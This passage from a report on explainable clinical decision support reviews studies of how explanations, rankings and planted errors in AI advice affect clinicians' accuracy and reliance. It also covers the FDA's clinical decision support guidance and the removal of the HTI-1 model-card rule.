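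Emery, Morris and colleagues (2007) later tested similar support in primary care, in a randomised trial of software for managing inherited cancer risk (*The GRAIDS Trial*). Walraven, Verhoeven and colleagues (2023), in *Pros and cons of streamlining and use of computerised clinical decision support*, call the growth in patients to discuss at cancer team meetings unsustainable, and name decision support as one of two main ways to reorganise the meetings.

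### Miller's proposal: evidence without a recommendation

PROforma programs show arguments for every option but also mark the ones they recommend. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed an approach called evaluative AI, which leaves out the recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) summarises his proposal.

Miller criticizes the usual design, in which a system recommends one answer and then gives reasons for it. Designers hope that users will accept the answer if the explanation is good and reject it if the explanation is poor. Miller's review found that explanations often have little effect on what people decide. Some users trust the machine too much (automation bias), and others trust it too little and dismiss right answers. A user who disagrees gets little help, because the system explains only its own answer and not the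 user's alternative.

The proposal also draws on a theory that experts think by forming a hypothesis, looking for evidence that fits or conflicts with it, and revising it or switching to another. An evaluative system would support this process by providing evidence for and against whichever hypotheses the user wants to explore.

In Miller's example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions filters out unlikely conditions, then presents several plausible ones, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common and less dangerous skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). It lists the evidence for and against each, and the clinician decides.

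The most obvious drawback of this approach is the time and effort it takes. Miller accepts this and recommends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions where the user has time to explore. Even then, users may prefer a simple recommendation. The GPs who ignored CAPSULE's reasons could have seen them with one keystroke, and some of the emergency clinicians interviewed about decision support wanted to be told plainly whether an action was recommended.

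Leaving out the recommendation can also discard useful information. Suppose a system picks the right diagnosis in 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician working alone does so in 75. A clinician who always accepted the system's answer would be right 90 times. One who saw only the evidence would need to gain 15 correct diagnoses from it to match that. A clinician who could use the evidence to catch half of the system's ten errors, without rejecting any of its correct answers, would be right 95 times. The better design therefore depends on how accurate the system is and how well clinicians can recognise its mistakes. In CAPSULE, all the measurable benefit came from the ranking, which supports keeping the recommendation, but the ranking was never wrong.

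Finally, an evaluative system still influences the decision through the evidence it selects. If the skin system wrongly filters out melanoma, the clinician sees balanced arguments about the remaining conditions but none about melanoma. If the system lists five strong points for one condition and one weak point for another, it is in effect recommending the first. The clinician can ask about a missing condition, but the answer comes from the same system that left it out.

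### A cerebral palsy predictor and nine infants

Recent studies have tested parts of this idea, though none of the four described here compared an evaluative system with a recommending version of the same system. Many explanation methods are never tested with users. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) checked 274 candidate papers on healthcare applications, excluded 84 because they contained no evaluation with users, and kept 82.

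Sporsem and colleagues followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system that predicts cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement, from three-minute videos of infants. Three clinicians tried it on nine infants. The hospital let the team show the clinicians each prediction only after they had decided on the infant's further care.

The first version showed only a percentage. For the second infant this was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried and had already planned another examination. One of them, a specialist in the condition, asked to see what the model had detected in the video. The developers added a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that the clinicians could replay the highest-risk parts. They had expected to need technical explanations such as SHAP charts instead.

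The third infant's overall risk was 8%, but the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed those seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when there are no other signs.

The system and the clinicians disagreed seriously about the eighth infant. The clinicians had judged the risk to be low, but the system predicted a risk of 76%. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" The specialist watched the video again and then did another assessment of the infant's movements, and the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

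The graph was useful because it directed the clinicians to evidence they could judge for themselves. It accurately shows when the model's estimate rose, but not what the model detected. The clinicians identified the clenched fist themselves, and people who search a suspicious stretch of video for a reason may well find one whether or not the model used it. The study examined how three people worked and what they trusted. It had no comparison group and did not measure whether their decisions became more accurate. That would be hard to measure quickly because clinicians usually cannot diagnose cerebral palsy confidently until a child is one or two. The graph also showed no evidence for competing diagnoses, so this was only a partial test of Miller's proposal.

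### Three arguments about blackouts

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, came closer to arguments about options. They asked eight physicians at two German hospitals to read ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting, and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. After making their own diagnosis, the physicians rated three kinds of computer-generated explanation:

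- an attribution argument, which gave two features of the case that supported the diagnosis;
- a counterfactual argument, which described how the case would have to differ for each of the other diagnoses to be more likely;
- an exclusion argument, which gave two reasons for ruling out each of the other diagnoses.

The physicians found the attribution arguments easiest to understand and most plausible. They rated all three kinds of argument as incomplete or only moderately complete, and most would not have used any of them to explain a case to a colleague.

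The physicians gave the computer's exclusion arguments low marks, although they often ruled out the other diagnoses when they wrote their own explanations. In interviews, they said nobody had told them how reliable the system was. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous. So the low marks may reflect problems with these particular arguments more than an objection to arguing against alternatives.

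The study measured only the physicians' preferences. They could not change their diagnoses after seeing an explanation, and they had little room to improve, since all eight had given the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases.

The clinicians' preference for attribution arguments also needs careful interpretation because of how the researchers made those arguments. They used LIME to find the two features that most influenced the model. If medical experts had not listed a feature as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that was on the list. This replacement makes an argument more plausible, but it can hide a bad reason that a supervisor would want to know about.

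### AICare: more confidence, but not clearly more accuracy

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) measured both clinicians' opinions and their performance. Their system, AICare, estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman expecting more than one baby will give birth early. It plots the risk over successive visits, ranks the factors behind it, and adds advice written by a language model. It explains one prediction and does not give arguments for competing options.

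Sixteen participants at three hospital sites, including doctors, nurses and medical students, each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary record. They reported a lower mental workload and more confidence with AICare. The 12 participants with usable screen recordings took about the same time per case, averaging 118 seconds with AICare and 113 without it.

Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight participants, who made 29 correct assessments out of 40 (72.5%) with AICare and 25 out of 40 (62.5%) without it. This difference could easily be due to chance. With AICare, the five senior clinicians improved from 14 correct out of 25 to 20, while the three juniors fell from 11 out of 15 to 9. Neither change was statistically significant. A system that raises confidence without clearly improving accuracy could make a supervisor less likely to question a mistake.

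The recordings hint at why experience might matter. Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors and compared different views about four times as often. Yet in the full study, junior clinicians rated AICare as more useful than senior clinicians did. Only three of the recordings came from juniors, so the pattern needs testing in a larger study.

### Conditional plans for lung cancer

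The largest of the recent studies, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), evaluated a system called MedGPT Clinical Explorer (MCE). MCE lists possible treatments whose suitability depends on facts that are still missing. For each one, it states what must be true before the treatment can go ahead and what to do if that turns out to be false.

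One of MCE's plans was for a 68-year-old who needed continuous oxygen and whose lung cancer might have returned after surgery. Radiotherapy might control the tumour but could permanently damage the patient's already scarred lungs. MCE ranked a conservative course of radiotherapy first, provided that tests confirmed the recurrence and showed that the patient could tolerate the treatment. If they did not, it proposed gentler treatment to relieve symptoms. If the answer remained unclear, it advised holding off on more intensive treatment and reassessing the patient. Unlike Miller's design, this plan ranks the options, but it also shows the supervisor which test result should change the choice.

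In the experiment, 250 physicians from 98 institutions each wrote plans for nine patients, drawn from 40 cases. They wrote three plans unaided, three with reference material retrieved from MCE's knowledge base, and three with MCE itself. Each plan received a score from 0 to 100 for how fully it met requirements that 20 senior specialists had written for each case.

| Support | Average score | Gain over unaided plans in describing treatment options and their conditions |
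|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | – |
| Reference material | 61.1 | about 12 points |
| MCE | 66.3 | 20.6 points |

The two kinds of support used the same knowledge base, so MCE's 5.2-point advantage probably came from how it selected and organised the material. Adding reasons to CAPSULE's ranked list of drugs brought no further benefit. But a treatment plan for a complex cancer has to include alternatives and conditions, and here physicians seem to have used what the system gave them.

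However, plans score higher for containing the kind of content that MCE supplies, which is not the same as choosing better treatment. The study did not measure whether any patient did better. AI judges scored the plans, and their scores agreed reasonably well with two surgeons' opinions of whether a plan was acceptable for clinical discussion. But when the researchers deleted relevant content from plans as a check, the score fell in only 20 of 36 tests and rose in 15. The developers had also used all the cases while building or evaluating the system, and several authors work for Medlinker, the company behind it.

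In 12 of 40 complete MCE outputs, at least one AI judge flagged a contradiction, an omission or a condition attached to the wrong action in the plan. Conditional options can therefore be clearly laid out and still lead to the wrong care, so the supervisor has to check the links between the options as well as the options themselves.

When MCE wrote plans in the same format as the physicians, its plans scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who had its help. Much of what MCE could supply was missing from the physicians' final plans. The researchers did not record which parts of MCE's advice the physicians read, adopted or rejected, so they could not tell whether the physicians had overlooked the missing content or had good reasons to leave it out.

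## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

In several of those experiments, the advice was always right, or the researchers did not record how clinicians responded when it was wrong. But a supervisor is there mainly to catch errors. When most of a system's advice is right, an explanation that persuades clinicians to follow the advice more often will tend to raise their average accuracy, even if it doesn't help them catch errors. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often clinicians accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

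### Measuring reliance

Suppose a system makes 100 treatment recommendations, and 80 are correct. When clinicians reject a recommendation, they choose an acceptable treatment half of the time. They can do so even after rejecting a correct recommendation, because a patient may have more than one acceptable treatment. The hospital then adds explanations, which make clinicians more willing to accept both correct and wrong advice.

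| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 95% (76 of 80) | 98% (78.4 of 80) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 60% (12 of 20) | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Right answers after a rejection | 6 | 3.3 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.0% | 81.7% |

Accuracy barely changes, while the number of accepted errors rises from 12 to 15. If the explanations had persuaded clinicians to accept all the correct advice, accuracy would have risen to 82.5% with the same 15 accepted errors. That would have looked like a small success in a study that measured only accuracy.

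In general:

Change in accuracy = p × (1 − r) × Δa − (1 − p) × r × Δb

Here p is the share of advice that is correct, r is the share of rejections that end in a right answer, and Δa and Δb are the changes in acceptance of correct and wrong advice. The value of r depends on how well clinicians do by themselves, and one half is realistic for hard cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the best treatment in 47.1% of 225 decisions.

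Acceptance rates don't show whether wrong advice caused a mistake, because a clinician who accepts a wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone. To find out, researchers need to know the clinician's own answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* compares 46 physicians' own answers with the model's. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

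Physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when it had a supporting citation, but they also adopted correct advice more often, at 77% compared with 34%. The citations seem to have made physicians more compliant without making them better at telling good advice from bad. However, the researchers sorted the advice by whether it had a supporting citation, so the cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways.

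Many researchers measure "appropriate reliance" with a single score that counts both correct recommendations accepted and wrong ones rejected. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they did not measurably help participants reject wrong advice, which participants overrode 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance.

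The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that researchers measured accuracy much more often than whether clinicians agreed with the advice. Only five of the studies it covered measured all three of accuracy, decisions, and attitudes such as trust.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on advice they had deliberately made worse. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term damage to the lungs and airways).

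Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
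| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and this could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the experiment does not exclude a moderate benefit.

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The heatmaps therefore contained a clue to the fault, but it was hard to interpret. A clinician had to notice that the coloured area was bone, remember that bones thin with age, and conclude that the model was responding to the patient's age instead of the lungs. A plain statement that the prediction depended mostly on age might have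 made the advice easier to reject, but the experiment did not test this.

Other tests of explanations for medical images have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. By contrast, the 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone, and the gain was unrelated to their experience. Both studies' figures are for overall accuracy, so the dermatologists may have rejected more wrong predictions or may only have accepted more correct ones.

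### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Written advice from a language model can mislead even physicians trained to use one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

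Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the reasoning score on those cases probably fell by about twice the average, or around 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the physicians may have avoided the errors only because they didn't consult it.

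Wrong information from any source might have had the same effect. The trial cannot show whether it would, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If the source makes no difference, "automation bias" is a misleading name for the result, and a hospital should not expect a warning specifically about AI to solve the problem.

Being sceptical of AI may not be enough to protect clinicians from wrong advice. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them. This happened regardless of the physicians' attitude to AI or how reliable they thought the system was.

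*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, designed to direct physicians' attention to the doubtful cases. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

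The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light gives the physician a reason to examine one case more closely than another but, unlike an explanation, gives no reasons for believing the answer. The result covers both warnings together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed little. Planted errors may also be easier for the other models to detect than natural ones. If all the models share a misconception, the light could be reassuring when the advice is wrong.

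### Step-by-step reasoning or a list of diagnoses?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, with any errors left in, in one of three formats, including a list of competing diagnoses and a single diagnosis with its reasoning. The list may be safer because it reminds the doctor that there are alternatives.

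| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five, with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

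Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. This fits the comparison with the ranked list, but not the comparison with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists followed almost exactly the same share of wrong advice with or without the reasoning. The reasoning did change their response to good advice. When GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time in the step-by-step format and 81.2% of the time in the diagnosis-only format.

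GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning step by step, which gave that format an advantage before any radiologist saw it. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a correct answer with step-by-step reasoning were still about 1.7 times those with the bare diagnosis and 2.8 times those with the list.

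They also compared the formats using only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists then scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. Radiologists could hardly have scored so high unless GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them, so this fairer comparison has little bearing on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice.

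Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did so badly because five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. But in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the radiologists could have found the correct diagnosis second on the list.

The ranking may therefore have done as much harm as any missing option. In the published example, the list marks its first diagnosis as the best fit and gives reasons why the others are less likely. Miller proposed showing evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending one, so the experiment did not test that design. The formats also produced different errors, and those in the list may have been more tempting.

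### Family doctors, students and the public

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave the same kinds of explanation to people with very different amounts of medical knowledge. Participants saw a prediction with the model's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, a set of similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

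The 623 lay participants had to decide whether skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them.

| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

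The written explanations made the AI's correct predictions more helpful and its errors more damaging. They still gave the largest average gain, because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, written explanations would beat plain predictions on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. For each photograph, they named up to three possible diagnoses from a wide range of skin diseases. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues think physicians use an explanation to check a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form one.

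That may be true, but accuracy is a poor measure of resistance here. A group that is right 11.5% of the time has little room to get worse, and a physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would appear to have resisted the advice.

Better evidence for the role of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether or not its advice was right.

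Wrong advice can greatly reduce the accuracy of even highly accurate specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions from a supposed AI system were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and less steeply, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test whether explaining the suggestions would help.

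*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) highlights that physicians in the skin study gained most when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. They gained 25.8 points with the plain prediction and 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. With written explanations, however, physicians' confidence corresponded more closely to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, and it is useful because a physician who is rightly unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

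### Who decides first?

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half of the participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The others saw the AI's advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer after the advice had disappeared from the screen. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups.

The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own opinion. This was the largest increase for any kind of explanation, and it is the main evidence that physicians' resistance weakens when they see the advice first.

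The evidence is thin. The eight groups had about 19 physicians each, so 19 percentage points is roughly four physicians. The definition of deferential is also loose, because it would include a physician who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the two or three cases it got wrong. Weaker diagnosticians are therefore more likely to meet the definition, which makes it less surprising that the deferential participants had performed worse before they saw any advice.

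Other research supports showing the advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic support in which suggestions clearly improved accuracy if physicians received them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. The two findings are compatible because advice has more influence on someone who has not yet made up their mind, which is useful when the advice is right and harmful when it is wrong.

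Whether clinicians should see the system's advice before or after making their own diagnosis depends on the purpose of the review. A junior doctor who may not think of a rare disease could benefit from seeing a list of possibilities early. A supervisor checking the system for mistakes has a stronger reason to write down a diagnosis first, though this takes time and requires a system that can withhold its answer. Physicians who review a finished AI note, as g-AMIE's reviewers did, normally see the system's conclusion first.

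### Can the reader check the evidence?

A reader who can compare an explanation with the original evidence has some chance of finding a mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. Lay people could look at the same mole the AI had assessed, but most could not judge whether its border was irregular enough to matter, so they had little basis for disputing a written explanation that said it was.

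Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, designed an explanation that directs the reader back to the X-ray. They asked 56 medical students, residents and senior physicians whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 of them. Half of the participants could open an evidence card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the bottom of the lung. The card gave no second opinion or confidence score.

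The researchers tracked participants' eye movements. When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the cards looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for the others. They also looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3. They accepted wrong advice without any recorded check, such as zooming in or opening a card, in 31.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for the others.

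The extra checking made little difference to the answers. Participants with the cards rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, and the others rejected 51.2%. The difference is about nine rejections out of 168, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Looking back and forth can also be a sign of confusion. Still, the cards increased checking, and the increase was largest when the advice was wrong, which is when a supervisor needs help.

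People who check explanations should also distrust bad ones. Radiologists showed little sign of this in Spitzer's experiment with step-by-step reasoning. They accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the explanation was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). The comparison is rough because the cases differed, but if the radiologists had been judging each diagnosis by its reasoning, the faulty explanations should have made some of them less willing to accept it. In the skin study, lay people trusted poor written explanations more than poor heatmaps or poorly chosen similar images.

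Designers can make faults even harder to see by correcting the explanation but not the model behind it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the ten factors that most influenced each dose. A panel of doctors identified factors that conflicted with medical knowledge, and engineers adjusted the explanation software until its output made medical sense to the panel. They did not apply these corrections to the neural network that predicts the dose.

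With this system, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident. An odd reason on the screen, such as a factor that raised the dose when it should have lowered it, can be the only visible sign that the network has made an error. If the software removes such reasons because they look odd, the clinician loses that warning.

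### What carries over from older models?

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Jabbour and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and early 2023 with an X-ray classifier. The later experiments used GPT-4V, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on cases like these, so the average gains in accuracy are out of date.

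Findings about how people respond to wrong advice are likely to remain valid longer, especially where researchers planted the errors or set the error rate themselves. In the X-ray study with evidence cards, for example, the advice did not come from a working AI system. But a better model's errors may be rarer and more plausible than the planted ones, and clinicians who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

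Better models also make it harder to notice when explanations do harm. Suppose the system in the opening example were right 98 times out of 100 instead of 80, and explanations changed clinicians' acceptance rates by the same amounts. Accuracy would rise from about 96.0% to 97.3%, so the explanations would look like a clear improvement. Yet clinicians would reject only 25% of the wrong advice, down from 40% without explanations. A hospital would discover this only by tracking the wrong recommendations separately, and with two errors in every 100 cases, it would need thousands of cases to measure the change reliably.

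## What must a system disclose by law?

Researchers chose the explanations that clinicians saw in those experiments, but in ordinary use developers disclose what their customers ask for and what the law requires. Most legal duties cover general facts about the model, such as its purpose, the data it learned from and how often it is right. A hospital needs these facts to decide whether to buy a system, but they do not explain why the system made its recommendation for one patient. A supervisor might learn from a sepsis model's documentation that nobody has tested the model on children, but not that tonight's patient has a high score because of a fever explained by a recent operation.

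### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and its developer may need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision software that meets four conditions:

- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
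- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports the decisions of a health professional. Software that advises patients directly is a device.
- Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways.

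Software must meet all four conditions to avoid being classed as a device, so a good explanation is not always enough. A program that detects hip fractures on X-rays is a device no matter how well it explains its results. But a radiologist's written report counts as medical information, so a program that analyzes the report instead of the image can meet the conditions.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

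- **Intended use:** what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** what information the software needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be.
- **Method and validation:** a plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of studies that tested it, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their own patients.
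- **Knowns and unknowns for this patient:** the relevant facts about the patient, and any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

Everything except the last item is the same for every patient, so a developer could print it in a manual. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the software applied its logic to the individual patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. It also advises developers to put the most important information first and make further detail available, much as the PROforma screens did.

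One program in the FDA's worked examples suggests treatments for kidney failure by applying practice guidelines. It is exempt because it identifies the guidelines, describes how the patient's data match their criteria and reports any missing data. In Toulmin's terms, it gives the clinician the data, the warrant and the backing.

Another program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. It includes a statement of its purpose and a summary of its performance. But the FDA would still regulate it as a device, because clinicians cannot tell which information it takes from the record, whether its results would hold for their patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA would also regulate a program that ranks treatments for depression, partly because it does not identify the studies that best match the patient.

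The FDA does not recommend any test of whether the basis a system displays for a recommendation is the one that produced it. A program that applies guideline rules can display the same rules it used, but a language model may cite a guideline that had no effect on its choice.

### Why urgent decisions do not qualify

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because urgency increases automation bias and the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it displays all the reasons for its recommendation.

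Two of the agency's examples concern digoxin, a drug of the digitalis family. A program can be exempt if it points out low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a check similar to one in Swartout's digitalis advisor. A program that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device, because the decision is urgent and the output is a specific instruction. Similarly, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may be exempt, but software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is regulated.

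Classifying urgent software as a device gives the regulator authority over its safety and effectiveness when the clinician cannot be expected to check the reasons, but it does not oblige the developer to explain each recommendation better. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on the software's intended use rather than on what clinicians do with it. A program for routine blood pressure treatment can qualify for the exemption even if busy doctors approve its suggestions within seconds.

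### When only one option is appropriate

The third condition covers software that supports or provides recommendations, and the FDA interprets this to exclude a specific output or directive. A list of options qualifies, even if the software ranks them. When only one option was reasonable, a developer might therefore have had to add poor alternatives to avoid regulation.

Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the conditions. A program may, for example, recommend a single antibiotic, or give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The FDA calls this enforcement discretion, which means the software may still legally be a device but the agency chooses not to treat it as one.

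The guidance sets no numerical threshold for when alternatives are improbable enough to leave out, so somebody has to decide. In this report's opening case, a system that displayed only its first choice, cholecystitis, would have hidden the right answer. Listing the rejected options with the reasons against them would reduce this risk, but the FDA does not specifically recommend it.

### Model cards, and their removal

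A separate American rule, HTI-1, required vendors to describe to hospitals the models behind predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies electronic health record software, completed the rule in December 2023. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023).

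Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that vendors had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. People often call such a list a model card. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* makes clear that these duties applied to any predictive tool that a vendor supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company had developed it.

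A model card describes a tool in general. A hospital might learn from it that a readmission score performs poorly for people over 80, but not which findings led to one patient's score.

ONC then proposed to remove the requirement as part of a wider deregulation, HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* summarises the proposal, which would have dropped 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria. The final rule was milder overall, removing 14 criteria, revising seven and leaving 39 intact, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But the rule still abolished the model cards, along with the duties to manage the tools' risks and keep the information up to date.

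ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Department of Health and Human Services* that the rule takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the end date for the model-card and risk-management duties.

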